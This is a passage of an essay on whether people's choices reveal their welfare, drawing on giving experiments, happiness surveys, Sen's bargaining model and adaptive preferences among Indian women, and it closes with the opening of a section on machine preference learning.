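The more equal allocations were worth $0.38 less to people when they saw that the computer could have given them more money. They were then no longer clearly better off when the computer chose the equal split than when they chose it themselves. The remaining difference was $0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of what bothered people about choosing to share may therefore have been seeing the money they were giving up, which bothers them whoever makes the decision.

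The less equal allocations were still worth $0.76 more when the computer chose them than when the participants did. These participants knew that their partner could have had more, but it bothered them much less when they hadn't made the decision. A planner who relied on choices would still exaggerate how much equal splits benefit the person paying for them, even if he explained exactly what he had rejected.

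### Checking the price of opting out

The same experiment tested the opt-out method. About half the participants could either play one of three divisions or take a fixed sum of between $3 and $5 and leave without their partner learning anything. Bernheim and colleagues estimated the value of each division in two ways. The first used only people's decisions to stay or leave, as earlier studies had done. The second used the feelings of people who had to play.

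| Options in the division | Value inferred from opting out | Value based on feelings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1.50, or $4 and $0 | $3.82 | $3.88 | −$0.06 |
| $2 and $2, or $4 and $0 | $4.11 | $5.01 | −$0.91 |
| $2 and $2, or $3.50 and $0 | $3.87 | $4.77 | −$0.90 |

(The first amount in each pair goes to the participant. Rounding explains the extra cent in the second row.)

In the two divisions that offered an equal split, the opt-out method understated the value of the chance to share by about 90 cents. Two errors had opposite effects on the estimate. People felt worse when they chose to leave with a sum of money than when the computer gave them that sum, so they were reluctant to leave, which made playing look better than it was. But having an exit also made sharing less rewarding for those who stayed, lowering the value of the more equal option by $0.42 on average. This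 made people more willing to leave, which made playing look worse than it was. The errors roughly cancelled out in the first division, and the second error was larger in the two with an equal split.

Participants still felt better when they left with a given sum than when they stayed, kept the same sum and let their partner see it. On average, they would have paid $1.15 to feel the first way rather than the second.

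Bernheim and colleagues also asked 496 people to imagine a collector for a children's hospital at the door. In one version, they knew who it was and could decide not to answer. In another, they were out and saw the visit later on a doorbell camera. The hospital would get nothing whether they ignored the bell or were out, but those inclined to give expected to feel guiltier if they had ignored it. The difference was more than 30% of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings.

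DellaVigna and colleagues' method assumes that ignoring the doorbell feels the same as being out. If people feel guilty about ignoring it, their behaviour understates what a ban on collectors would be worth to them. But the flyer itself may spoil the pleasure of giving, as the option to exit did in the laboratory experiment. We therefore can't tell from the laboratory result whether the $3.80 estimate is too high or too low.

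### Money, health and careers

Nobody in the experiment could gain or lose more than a few dollars, and larger sums might have outweighed the feelings about choosing. In March 2025 Bernheim and colleagues ran surveys about more serious decisions. In one, 58% of respondents said they avoided thinking about some financial decision because it made them feel bad. The figures were 38% for health decisions and 33% for career decisions.

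In another survey, 71% to 84% of respondents said they would do better in each of these areas if they spent more time on decisions about it. When asked why they didn't, 45% to 49% of these respondents gave an emotional reason, such as anxiety or feeling overwhelmed, while 28% to 39% cited lack of time. If someone picks the first pension plan on the list to get an unpleasant task over with, her choice doesn't show that she would want an adviser to pick that plan for her.

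Having someone else choose is not always a relief, though. The researchers asked people about raising the penalty for taking money out of a retirement account early from 10% to 30%, as a way to help them save. 44% said they would be better off with the higher penalty if they had chosen it themselves, but only 19% said so if the government imposed it. People also expected to feel much angrier if it was imposed. Some of this gap may come from the question itself, because people asked to imagine choosing a 30% penalty have to imagine wanting one, and someone who wants one has more to gain from it.

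These answers are about imagined situations, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effects, but they suggest that the direction of the error varies. A planner who relied on choices would overestimate how much people gain from compulsory saving, because they like making that decision themselves. When people divide money, the planner would overestimate how much they gain from compulsory sharing, because they dislike keeping everything when the decision is theirs.

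### Duty without a feeling to match

The method requires that people ultimately want only better states of mind for themselves. Bernheim and colleagues note that this doesn't make everyone selfish, since a person's state of mind can depend on how others are doing. The method can therefore easily accommodate sympathy, but it can accommodate commitment only if commitment works through some feeling, such as guilt at breaking a promise or pride in keeping it. The researchers acknowledge that their view leaves out anything people never become aware of, but the difficulty arises for Asha even though she knows exactly what her money did.

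Suppose Asha pays for the surgery even though she expects that the holiday would leave her happier and more satisfied, and only slightly guilty. A model that explains her choice by her expected feelings can explain it only by guilt, so it must give guilt enough weight to outweigh the other feelings. It then implies that the guilt would have been worse for her than losing the holiday. Asha would say that she expected only mild guilt and would have paid even if she had expected none. The experimenters estimated one set of weights for all participants, so a few people like Asha would hardly affect the results. If there were many, the weight on guilt would partly reflect their sense of duty, and the dollar figures would include that duty as if it were a feeling.

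If duty moved people in a way that none of the seven feelings captured, they should have chosen the more equal option more often than their ratings predicted. One of the experimenters' checks found that they chose it hardly more often than predicted. This counts against a large role for unfelt duty in these games, but one of the seven ratings was overall satisfaction. A woman who has done what she thinks right may give a high rating because she approves of her decision, even if she feels no better for it. Her sense of duty would then affect both the rating and the choice, and the check would not detect it.

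When only a few dollars are at stake, givers also can't sacrifice much. Someone who gives up $2 and avoids an afternoon of mild guilt may well be better off. Giving up a $500 holiday would have to spare them a great deal of guilt to leave them better off, so the larger the sum, the less likely it is that the emotional benefit makes up for the loss.

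## Surveys that compare choice with expected wellbeing

Large sacrifices are hard to study in a laboratory, so some economists describe them and ask people what they would do. They also ask which option would make the person happier or more satisfied. Asha would say that she would pay for the surgery but be happier on holiday. An analyst with both answers would at least know that she would not choose the option she expected to make her happier.

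### Sleep or another $60,000

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, wrote 13 scenarios, each with two options. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only six hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life as a whole. Some versions of the survey asked instead about life satisfaction or feeling happy in a typical week. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national telephone sample, and students at Cornell University.

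On average, people chose what they thought would make them happier 83% of the time. The match was closest for a choice between an apple and an orange, where only 5% of the students who expected one fruit to make them happier chose the other. Choices differed from expected happiness more often in bigger decisions. When offered an interesting summer internship or a boring one that would help their careers, 35% expected to be happier in the interesting one but would take the boring one. Careless answers would have produced errors in both directions, but only 3% would do the reverse.

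Two scenarios set something fun against something people might think they ought to do. When the students chose between a concert and a birthday, 15% would go to the birthday although they expected to be happier at the concert, and 7% would do the opposite. When the Denver patients chose between a concert and a duty, 65% would do the duty and expected to be happier for it, 7% would do the duty although they expected to be happier at the concert, and 12% would go to the concert although they expected to be happier doing the duty. So even in these scenarios, most people saw no conflict between their choice and their happiness. They may have expected to feel guilty at the concert, or been reluctant to say that doing their duty would make them less happy.

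The share of people who would ever give up happiness for something else may be higher than the 17% implied by the 83% figure, because it depends on how much they would have to give up. In a scenario about leaving a legacy or earning more, some patients saw three versions with different incomes. About 12% chose against their expected happiness at any one income, but 22% did so for at least one of the three.

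### When the family's happiness counts

The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life, so Benjamin and colleagues could estimate what else predicted their choices with expected happiness held fixed. A student's own happiness was by far the strongest predictor. One extra point on its seven-point scale went with a shift of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

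The weights behind these averages differ widely between decisions. The family's happiness had a weight of only 0.01 in the choice between the concert and the birthday, but 0.21 in the choice of internship, where the student's own happiness had a weight of 0.27.

This result is relevant to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. A student who takes the boring internship because her parents' delight would make her happy should already have counted that delight in her own happiness rating. If her family's happiness still helps predict her choice after accounting for that rating, she seems to care about it for another reason. Unreliable ratings could produce the same pattern. But when Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 230 students twice and corrected for inconsistent answers, the average weight on family happiness rose from 0.08 to 0.11. Purpose, control and status are more ambiguous,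 since a philosopher could count any of them as part of the student's own good.

### Medical graduates and their partners

The answers to these questions had no consequences for the respondents. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three co-authors studied a real decision. Graduates of American medical schools rank the residencies (hospital training programmes) where they have interviewed, and a matching system uses these rankings to assign places. The system gives students good reason to rank programmes honestly, and they usually spend months deciding.

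The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after the deadline, before they knew their placements. For each of their top four programmes, students rated how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with life, and where their life would fall between the worst and best possible for them. They also rated nine features of each programme, including how desirable it was for their spouse or partner. The table shows how strongly four of these features predicted students' rankings of the programmes by each standard.

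| Feature | Choice | Daily happiness | Life satisfaction | Best possible life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Prestige | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

To see what the numbers mean, take two programmes that differ only in that one is 20 points better for the student's partner on a 100-point scale. Multiplying 0.20 by 2.6 gives 0.52, and by 0.5 gives 0.10. The model then implies these probabilities for the programme the partner would like more:

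student ranks it higher: *e*^0.52 / (1 + *e*^0.52) = 63%

student expects to be happier there: *e*^0.10 / (1 + *e*^0.10) = 52%

So a partner's wishes often changed which programme students chose, but hardly changed where they expected to be happy.

Career prospects also mattered much more for choice than for daily happiness, but the difference nearly disappeared when students judged which programme would give them the best possible life. They seem to have thought that a good career would benefit them in a way that daily happiness doesn't reflect. This explanation works less well for the partner's wishes, which had a weight of 2.6 in choice and only 1.0 in judgements of the best possible life. That gap is probably the best evidence in these surveys that people knowingly give up some of their own good for someone else.

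The evidence isn't conclusive, because a couple may bargain, and a student may give way to avoid an argument. Of the students surveyed, 17% said the list they submitted was not their "true preference order". About a third of them had ranked programmes strategically or made a mistake, and most of the others who gave a reason mentioned family or location. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these lists may represent household preferences. In Hausman's usage, such a student still preferred the programme she ranked first.

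### Morality as one of 136 aspects of life

In the residency survey, the researchers chose the nine features themselves. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled a list of 136 aspects of life from work in philosophy, psychology and economics. About 4,600 Americans chose between paired options that differed in a few randomly selected aspects. For example, one option might offer somewhat more happiness and the other slightly better family relationships. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave each aspect.

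Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights, but the family's wellbeing, financial and physical security, freedom of choice, and being moral and having a meaningful life had weights at least as large. When respondents voted on policies affecting everyone in the country, they also gave a lot of weight to political rights and compassion for the poor.

Benjamin and colleagues propose using weights like these to build an index of each person's wellbeing. They start from the principle that a person is better off with what she would choose if she were well informed. On that principle, a high weight on morality means that people are better off when they act morally. But respondents could have given morality a high weight because they would sacrifice their own good for it, and the index would then count their sacrifices as gains. The weight may also be too high because,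 as the researchers acknowledge, people tend to favour options that sound admirable.

### Happy and ill, or healthy and grumpy

The 2012 method has produced similar results elsewhere, including agreement of 84% to 90% among low-income South Africans. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, doubt that such figures show how much people care about happiness. Someone might choose the better-paid job because she wants the money and then predict that getting what she wants will make her happier. One of their reviewers pointed out that people might also predict smiling more in the life they prefer, but nobody would conclude that smiling is their main goal.

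Adler and colleagues therefore included happiness in the descriptions of the lives they asked people to compare. In one pair, you either feel satisfied but don't have enough money to get by, or have enough money but feel dissatisfied. Nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States took part, and most of them chose between a feeling (happiness, satisfaction or a sense that life is worthwhile) and income, health, family, career or education.

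Respondents chose the life that would feel better about 60% of the time. The main exception was health. In Britain, only 31% would choose being satisfied with life but in poor health over being dissatisfied but healthy, whereas 77% chose satisfaction when the alternative was a successful career.

The researchers also asked, "Which life is better?" If people had been choosing health at the expense of their own good, they should have called the happier life better more often than they chose it. The two rates differed by only about one percentage point. This suggests that most people who chose health thought it made for a better life, even with less happiness. But Adler and colleagues did not ask which life was better *for the person living it*, and people can call a life better because they admire it. Their scenarios also left out duties to strangers, promises and principles. Unlike Asha, someone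 who chooses health over happiness is weighing two things that could both be good for her.

People's answers also depend on their own lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) reports a newer survey of 4,000 people in the same two countries, in which happier people were more likely to choose happy lives and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that everyone trades happiness against health at the average rate.

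### How the same feelings can give opposite answers

A gap between choice and expected happiness can appear even when someone chooses purely for her own good and makes no mistake. Suppose Mia has two job offers and cares equally about enjoyment and pride in her work. She expects the first job to give her 8 for enjoyment and 5 for pride, and the second to give her 4 and 10. By her own standard, the jobs are worth

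first job: (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5

second job: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7

so she takes the second. But suppose she uses "happy" mainly for enjoyment, which she counts twice when someone asks how happy she would be:

first job: (8 + 8 + 5) / 3 = 7

second job: (4 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 6

If she uses "satisfied" mainly for pride, she counts that twice instead:

first job: (8 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6

second job: (4 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 8

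A researcher who asks about happiness will conclude that Mia is giving something up, while one who asks about satisfaction will conclude that she isn't, even though her feelings and choice are the same in both cases. Because of this aggregation problem, Bernheim and colleagues did not rely on happiness ratings alone in their experiment on giving.

Patients in Denver chose against their expected satisfaction 11% of the time and against their expected happiness 17% of the time. The closer match between satisfaction and choice may not make satisfaction the better measure of welfare. Adler and colleagues note that a question about being satisfied "all things considered" can sound like a question about which option better satisfies one's preferences. If satisfaction matches choice more closely because people include their duties in it, it is a worse guide than happiness to how much wellbeing they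 give up when they act from commitment.

### Questions that could separate the explanations

A student who takes the boring internship even though she expects to be happier in the interesting one may be sacrificing some of her own good for her parents. Or she may think a successful career is good for her in itself, or she may be making a mistake.

A wrong forecast of how the internships will feel can't explain the gap, because she uses the same forecast to choose and to predict her happiness. It could explain a gap between her choice and the happiness she later experiences. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues suggest another mistake, that people give too little weight to their feelings and too much to things they can count, such as pay. The 2012 results partly fit this. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing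 than when predicting their happiness. But only 7% of the students said that any choices they had made against their expected happiness were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them.

Some of the gap may come from asking the same people both questions. When different people answered each question, the average difference between the options' popularity and their expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, probably because some respondents who saw both had exaggerated the contrast. Reports of happiness can also mislead for other reasons, such as when long deprivation has lowered what people hope for.

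Benjamin and colleagues also asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose, which suggests weak will or outside pressure. Considerations other than happiness still mattered when the researchers analysed what respondents wanted to choose. Asking this question alongside a direct one about which option is better for the respondent could distinguish the main explanations of the student's choice.

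| Which is better for you? | Which would you want yourself to choose? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Boring internship | Boring internship | Her wellbeing includes more than happiness |
| Interesting internship | Boring internship | She is making a sacrifice for something else she values |
| Interesting internship | Interesting internship | Weak will or pressure from others |

The first question would need careful wording, such as "Leaving aside what you owe to other people, which would be better for you?" Otherwise she may just repeat which option she prefers. The residency survey came close with its question about the best possible life "for you", but a student might take that to mean the life she most approves of leading.

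Even a clear survey answer does not always reveal a respondent's motive. A student who says that a boring internship is better for her might still be taking it because she promised her parents. That would be commitment in Sen's wider sense. To detect it, a researcher would have to ask whether she would still take the internship if she expected it to be worse for her.

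## Self-sacrifice shaped by deprivation and social role

Asking people what is good for them helps only if they can answer, and some people have learned not to think about their own good.

In an invented example, Meena lives in a village where women eat after the men. She serves her husband Ravi and their children first and eats what is left, which is often too little. An analyst who infers her welfare from this choice will conclude that the small meal is better for her, the same mistake as counting Asha's $500 as a gain. But Asha, like the father in Overvold's argument, knew what she was giving up and could have told the analyst. Meena may say she is fine, because she has been a little hungry for most of her life and everyone she knows expects wives to eat least.

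An analyst who infers her welfare from her choice can therefore miss both what she loses and the fact that she might never have been willing to lose it if she had grown up with enough food and equal standing in her household. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it, or came to want less, in response to deprivation or restricted options.

### Dividing what a marriage adds

Many economic models of the family leave out Meena's problem. Some economists assume that a household divides resources optimally, and Gary Becker assumed that its members follow the wishes of an altruistic head. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987, published as a book chapter in 1990) starts from the fact that husbands and wives gain by cooperating but have opposed interests in how to divide the gains.

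Sen builds on John Nash's model of bargaining. Each person has a breakdown position, which is how well off they would be if cooperation failed. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their breakdown positions.

Suppose that Ravi would have a welfare of 40 on his own and Meena 20, and that together they have 100 to divide. Living together adds 40, and if both care only about themselves, Nash's solution splits this equally:

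Ravi: 40 + 20 = 60

Meena: 20 + 20 = 40

If Meena would have nothing on her own, living together adds 60 and her share falls to 30, so a worse breakdown position gives her a worse deal. Frequent pregnancy, illiteracy and lack of property worsen women's breakdown positions, and Sen points out that a bad deal now, such as less education, also weakens a woman's position in later bargaining.

Sen objects to Nash's model mainly because it assumes people perceive their own interests clearly. Observers had often reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Some scholars inferred that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replies that inequalities often last by "making allies out of the deprived", and that women's perceptions of their welfare change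 when they enter politics or take paid work. He adds that being ill or underfed is bad for someone whether or not she has a view about it.

On Sen's account, a person who attaches less value to her own wellbeing will tend to get a worse deal. He claims only the direction of this effect, but he mentions that one could apply Nash's method to perceived interests, and doing so shows how large the effect can be. In the earlier case, Meena would have 20 on her own. Suppose she counts half of Ravi's welfare as part of her interest, while he counts only his own. If she were on her own, her perceived interest would be 20 + ½(40) = 40.

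| Meena's share | Ravi's share | Gain as Meena perceives it | Ravi's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 30 | 70 | 25 | 30 | 750 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| 10 | 90 | 15 | 50 | 750 |

The product is largest when Meena gets 20, the same as she would have on her own. Ravi gets everything that living together adds, yet she perceives a gain of 20. The numbers would be the same whether she counted his welfare because she loved him or because her mother had taught her that wives should.

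People also get a better deal when others think they contribute more. Sen notes that families tend to judge contributions by cash earned rather than hours worked, so women who cook, clean and look after children all day can seem to contribute little. He cites Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur, India, who made lace at home for the world market. They regarded it as a spare-time activity that merely supplemented their husbands' work, and they gained little from it. By contrast, most of the women Zarina Bhatty studied in Allahabad's cheap cigarette industry had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said their families treated them better because of their earnings.

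Sen's regional figures for 1980 weakly support the same conclusion. In Africa outside the north, women's rate of "gainful" work was 65% of men's, and women lived 7% longer than men. In southern Asia, women's rate of work was 34% of men's, and their lives were 1% shorter than men's. But northern Africa had the lowest ratio, 16%, and women there still outlived men by 5%. Sen accepts that these data alone do not settle the question.

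### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence that deprived people understate their deprivation comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Nearly half the widowers (45.6% in Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, which recounts Sen's argument) called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words.

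Widows in India tend to be especially short of food and health care, so these widows are unlikely to have been much healthier than the widowers. Sen concludes that the widows had quietly accepted their situation. A planner who used complaints to decide whom to help would have directed medical care to the widowers.

This was one survey in one place, and there is another possible explanation. A widow who depended on her in-laws may have known that she was ill but seen no point, or some danger, in telling a visiting official. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) found only one published article that had tested Sen's view on Indian household data.

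Later surveys make the pattern look less general. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, used a 2004 national survey and found that illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers. If widows still understated their illnesses, the real gap was larger, but they were clearly now reporting illness. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey that recorded disabilities and other objective signs of ill health as well as people's ratings of their own health. They found that the region a woman lived in generally affected how she perceived her health. So expectations seem to influence such ratings, though not always enough to reverse a comparison, as they may have done in Singur.

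### Who eats last

About a quarter of Indian households expected women to eat after the men, according to the 2011 India Human Development Survey. For *When women eat last*, Hathi, Coffey and colleagues (2021) surveyed women aged 18 to 65 by phone in Bihar, Jharkhand and Maharashtra in 2018, using mental health questions from the World Health Organization's Self-Reporting Questionnaire. Women who ate last had worse mental health, even after the researchers allowed for socioeconomic status.

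The questionnaire covers symptoms such as sleeping badly, so a woman can report distress without deciding that her family treats her unfairly. Adaptation is therefore less likely to hide the loss. But the correlation does not show that eating last caused the distress, since a domineering husband could cause both.

*How gender norms affect anemia in select villages in rural Odisha, India* describes focus groups and interviews in which women gave different reasons for eating last. One said of her husband and children, "Their care is first. Then, I think about myself." Another, who ate the leftovers, said, "I have to adjust." The first woman seems to act from commitment or love, while the second sounds as if she has no choice. An observer who saw only their meals could not detect this difference. Some families in the same villages did not follow the custom and ate together.

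Research on newly married women in Nepal gives some reason to doubt that devotion fully explains why they eat last. Earlier writers described eating last as a new wife's way of showing respect to elders and love to children. *Do changes in women's household status in Nepal improve access to food* interprets it as a matter of power. Women's place in the eating order and the variety of their diets changed with their household status, and women were more likely to eat last where food was short. A new wife who ate last purely out of love should not stop when her status rises. But a new wife might sincerely believe that eating last is a junior wife's duty, in which case she would stop once she was no longer junior.

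In 2026, *Perinatal mental health and its social determinants* described how these demands conflict for women in rural Telangana who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Their families pressed them to put the household's food and income first and also to protect their own health for the baby's sake. Many had little say over what they ate or which chores they did. If the baby came to harm, others shamed them for not having eaten well and rested. The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows that a woman may fulfil one duty by failing in another. When she does, the fact that she eats little is poor evidence even of what she thinks she ought to do.

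### Sour grapes and the deferential wife

In Nussbaum's summary, the philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changes through a process he neither controls nor notices, so Elster thinks such preferences are a poor basis for social policy. He does not count preferences as adaptive when people deliberately train themselves to want less or change their minds because they have learned something. As a check, he proposes that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity has not shaped that want.

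Meena fails this check if Ravi's family would not let her eat first. But failing it does not show that her preference is adaptive, because people can want to do what they would have had to do anyway.

Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns too many adaptive preferences. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, but she gave up that ambition when she saw she couldn't achieve it. Most people who do the same are better off for it. Elster's fable also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. Sen's examples include women who have gone without something for so long, or heard so often that it was not for them, that they have never desired it.

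In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife. She wears the clothes her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud of how well she serves her family. Hill objects that she does not understand, or does not properly value, her own moral rights. A woman who knew she had an equal claim and gave it up for a good reason would not be servile in his sense.

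Hill's distinction helps separate Asha from the deferential wife, since Asha never thought that a stranger's interests mattered more than hers simply because of who they both were. But the distinction is about self-respect, and a hedonist could agree that the wife is servile and still think her life is going well. So we can't use Hill's argument to show that her deference makes her worse off. To show that, we need a standard for how well her life is going.

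### Nussbaum's standard and the charge of paternalism

Nussbaum's standard is a list of central human capabilities, things people should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence. Under this standard, giving up opera differs from giving up on enough food because people have a right to expect enough food.

Jayamma, one of the women Nussbaum writes about, worked at a brick kiln in India that paid women less than men for heavier work. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, and she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum says that anyone who bases policy on existing preferences alone must conclude that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are.

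To critics, this sounds like an expert deciding what poor women ought to want. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, makes this charge in *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. The concern is that if we can't trust people's choices to reflect their best interests, someone else will have to judge those interests for them.

Nussbaum's partial answer is that governments should aim at capability, not at what people do with it. A government should make sure that Meena can eat well, then leave her free to fast. This answers the charge fairly well for an adult who controls her own food. It works less well inside a household, because Ravi may eat the extra rations that reach Meena's kitchen. An official would have to look into the marriage to find out whether she is *able* to eat them.

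Judging someone's welfare is also different from deciding to overrule her. A nurse can conclude that Meena is underfed without making her eat. The charge of paternalism applies mainly to how the nurse acts on that conclusion.

Nussbaum gives some weight to what people want. For instance, she thinks it counts in favour of a government programme in Andhra Pradesh that the women it helped would not go back to their old lives. But this brings back the original problem, because deprivation can shape what people want. Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, argues that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach too. If poor people help to decide which capabilities belong on the list, they may leave off things they have stopped hoping for.

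A list of central capabilities is also too coarse for many sacrifices. It can show that Meena loses by going hungry, but not that Asha lost by missing her two-week beach holiday, because such a holiday is not a basic right.

### Khader and Agarwal on women's agency

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and if she would probably change it given better conditions and a chance to reflect on it. Khader criticises such preferences but denies that the people who have them generally lack autonomy. Meena may think she deserves less food than Ravi and still insist on deciding where the children go to school. She may also have good reasons for accepting one loss to avoid another.

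On this account, an outsider who suspects that Meena's preference is adaptive has a reason to talk to her and find out what her options are, but is not entitled to decide for her. This seems the best reply to the charge of paternalism, because Meena can show that the outsider is wrong. Its weakness is that the outsider has to predict what she would want in better conditions, and if he predicts wrongly, he will have mistaken her principle for an effect of poverty.

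The economist Bina Agarwal doubts that women like Meena misjudge their own interests as often as Sen suggests. In *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations* (1997), she argues that outward compliance can be a survival strategy for someone who cannot safely pursue her interests openly. She points to women in South Asia who defer to their husbands in public and keep secret savings. She also thinks apparent altruism can be self-interested. A woman with no land or pension may feed her sons well because she will depend on them when she is old.

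Nash's model partly supports her view. When Meena would have nothing on her own, she gets only 30 out of 100 even if she cares only about herself. An analyst who sees her small share, or a program trained on her choices, might infer devotion she does not feel. The same reasoning offers another explanation for the Singur widows' silence.

Strategy can't explain every case, though. Nussbaum met women in the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before the government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished, so they can't have been hiding a grievance about it. A woman can also combine strategy with sincere belief, by hiding money from her husband while believing that he should have the meat.

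### Signs that someone endorses a sacrifice

Meena misses the same amount of food whether or not she endorses eating last. But whether she endorses it affects how far we should trust her own account of her welfare, and how other people may reasonably respond.

One could ask her directly. Martins and Silva Leander's *Subjective Agency Indicator* describes a survey of 230 women about decisions on matters such as education, work, health and household chores. The women's answers could range from having no control, through outside pressure and wanting to please others, to full endorsement. This range separates the two women in Odisha better than a yes-or-no question would. But Hill's deferential wife would report full endorsement, and a woman whose mother-in-law could overhear her might do the same.

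**Choices in private.** If Meena eats more when nobody can see her, pressure was probably part of the reason she ate so little. In an experiment in the Philippines, published in 2009, the economist Nava Ashraf tested how privacy affects married people's financial choices. Some participants chose in private what to do with a sum of money, some knew their spouses would find out, and some had to discuss it with their spouses first. Men who chose in private put the money into their own accounts. Men whose wives would find out committed it to things they would consume themselves, and men who had to discuss it put it into their wives' accounts.

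Someone who saw only those last deposits might have thought the men were generous. The effects were stronger for men whose wives controlled the household's savings, and women whose husbands controlled the savings responded the same way, so who controlled the savings seems to have mattered more than gender.

Upbringing still shapes people's choices when nobody is watching. Hill's deferential wife would serve her husband's interests just as faithfully in private, and Meena may take the smallest piece of fish when she is alone in the kitchen. Private behavior can also mislead in the other direction. A woman who believes that her children should eat first may sneak some of their rice when she is very hungry and be ashamed of it. That would be weak will, and her belief may be as much her own as Asha's. A wife who hides money from her husband may seem self-interested but be sending it to a sick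 sister, which is another sacrifice.

After the government programme taught the women near Mahabubnagar about health and nutrition, they began to protest to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they kept flies off their food. This suggests that they had accepted their earlier conditions because they didn't know that anything better was possible. Their discontent also rose sharply, so a planner who judged the programme by satisfaction alone might have concluded that it had harmed them.

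A critic could say that the programme only replaced one set of taught preferences with another. The women's approval of the change does not fully answer this, because people also adapt to improvements. Elster gives the example of someone who prefers the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country, so that each move seems right afterwards. He thinks preferences based on learning are harder to reverse, so it would help to know whether the women would still want clean water after a year without it. Presumably they would, but it would be wrong to test this by depriving them of it.

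If Meena keeps eating last after food becomes plentiful, that does not prove that she endorses the practice either, because she may be following a thirty-year habit. If she stops, that does not show that her earlier sacrifice was adaptive, because someone who gives up food so that her children can eat has no reason to continue once there is enough for everybody.

**Choices after an independent income.** Earning her own wage would make it easier for Meena to refuse. Sen thinks outside earnings can improve a woman's breakdown position, give her a clearer idea of her own interests and make her contribution more visible. Because these effects occur together, any change in her choices is hard to interpret.

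Suppose Meena finds a job that would give her 40 if she lived alone. For simplicity, assume that she and Ravi still have 100 to divide when they live together and that she still counts half of his welfare as her own interest. Nash's solution now gives her 40 instead of 20. But her share would also have risen to 40 if she had stayed without a job and stopped counting Ravi's welfare. An observer who sees her share double after she starts work can't tell whether she has changed her mind about what she owes him or only has a better alternative to living with him.

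If the job doesn't change what Meena eats, she may endorse the sacrifice, or she may be handing her wages to Ravi because she is afraid of him. The lace makers of Narsapur earned money but gained little power from it. Before drawing any conclusion from Meena's generosity, a researcher would need to find out who controls her wages and whether she could leave.

These signs are more informative together than separately. Suppose Meena controls her own wages, has somewhere else to live and knows how much food she needs. She tells a friend in confidence that parents, including fathers, should go short before their children do. It would then be arrogant to treat her choice as merely a product of her upbringing, even though her upbringing probably influenced it, as Asha's did hers. If the children still need her share and she keeps giving it to them, an analyst should record the missed meals as a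 loss to her.

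## What machines can learn about welfare from human behaviour

A researcher who wants to know whether Meena endorses eating last can talk to her in private and find out who controls her wages. A preference learner, a program that uses people's choices, ratings or other behaviour to estimate what they value, usually has much less information. Engineers use such programs to plan routes, predict what drivers will do and train chatbots. The estimates serve the same role as utility in economics, and people can mistake them for measures of welfare just as easily.

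### How a preference learner works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward in the long run. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. It is much harder to write down the right numbers for clearing a table or choosing a pleasant route home.

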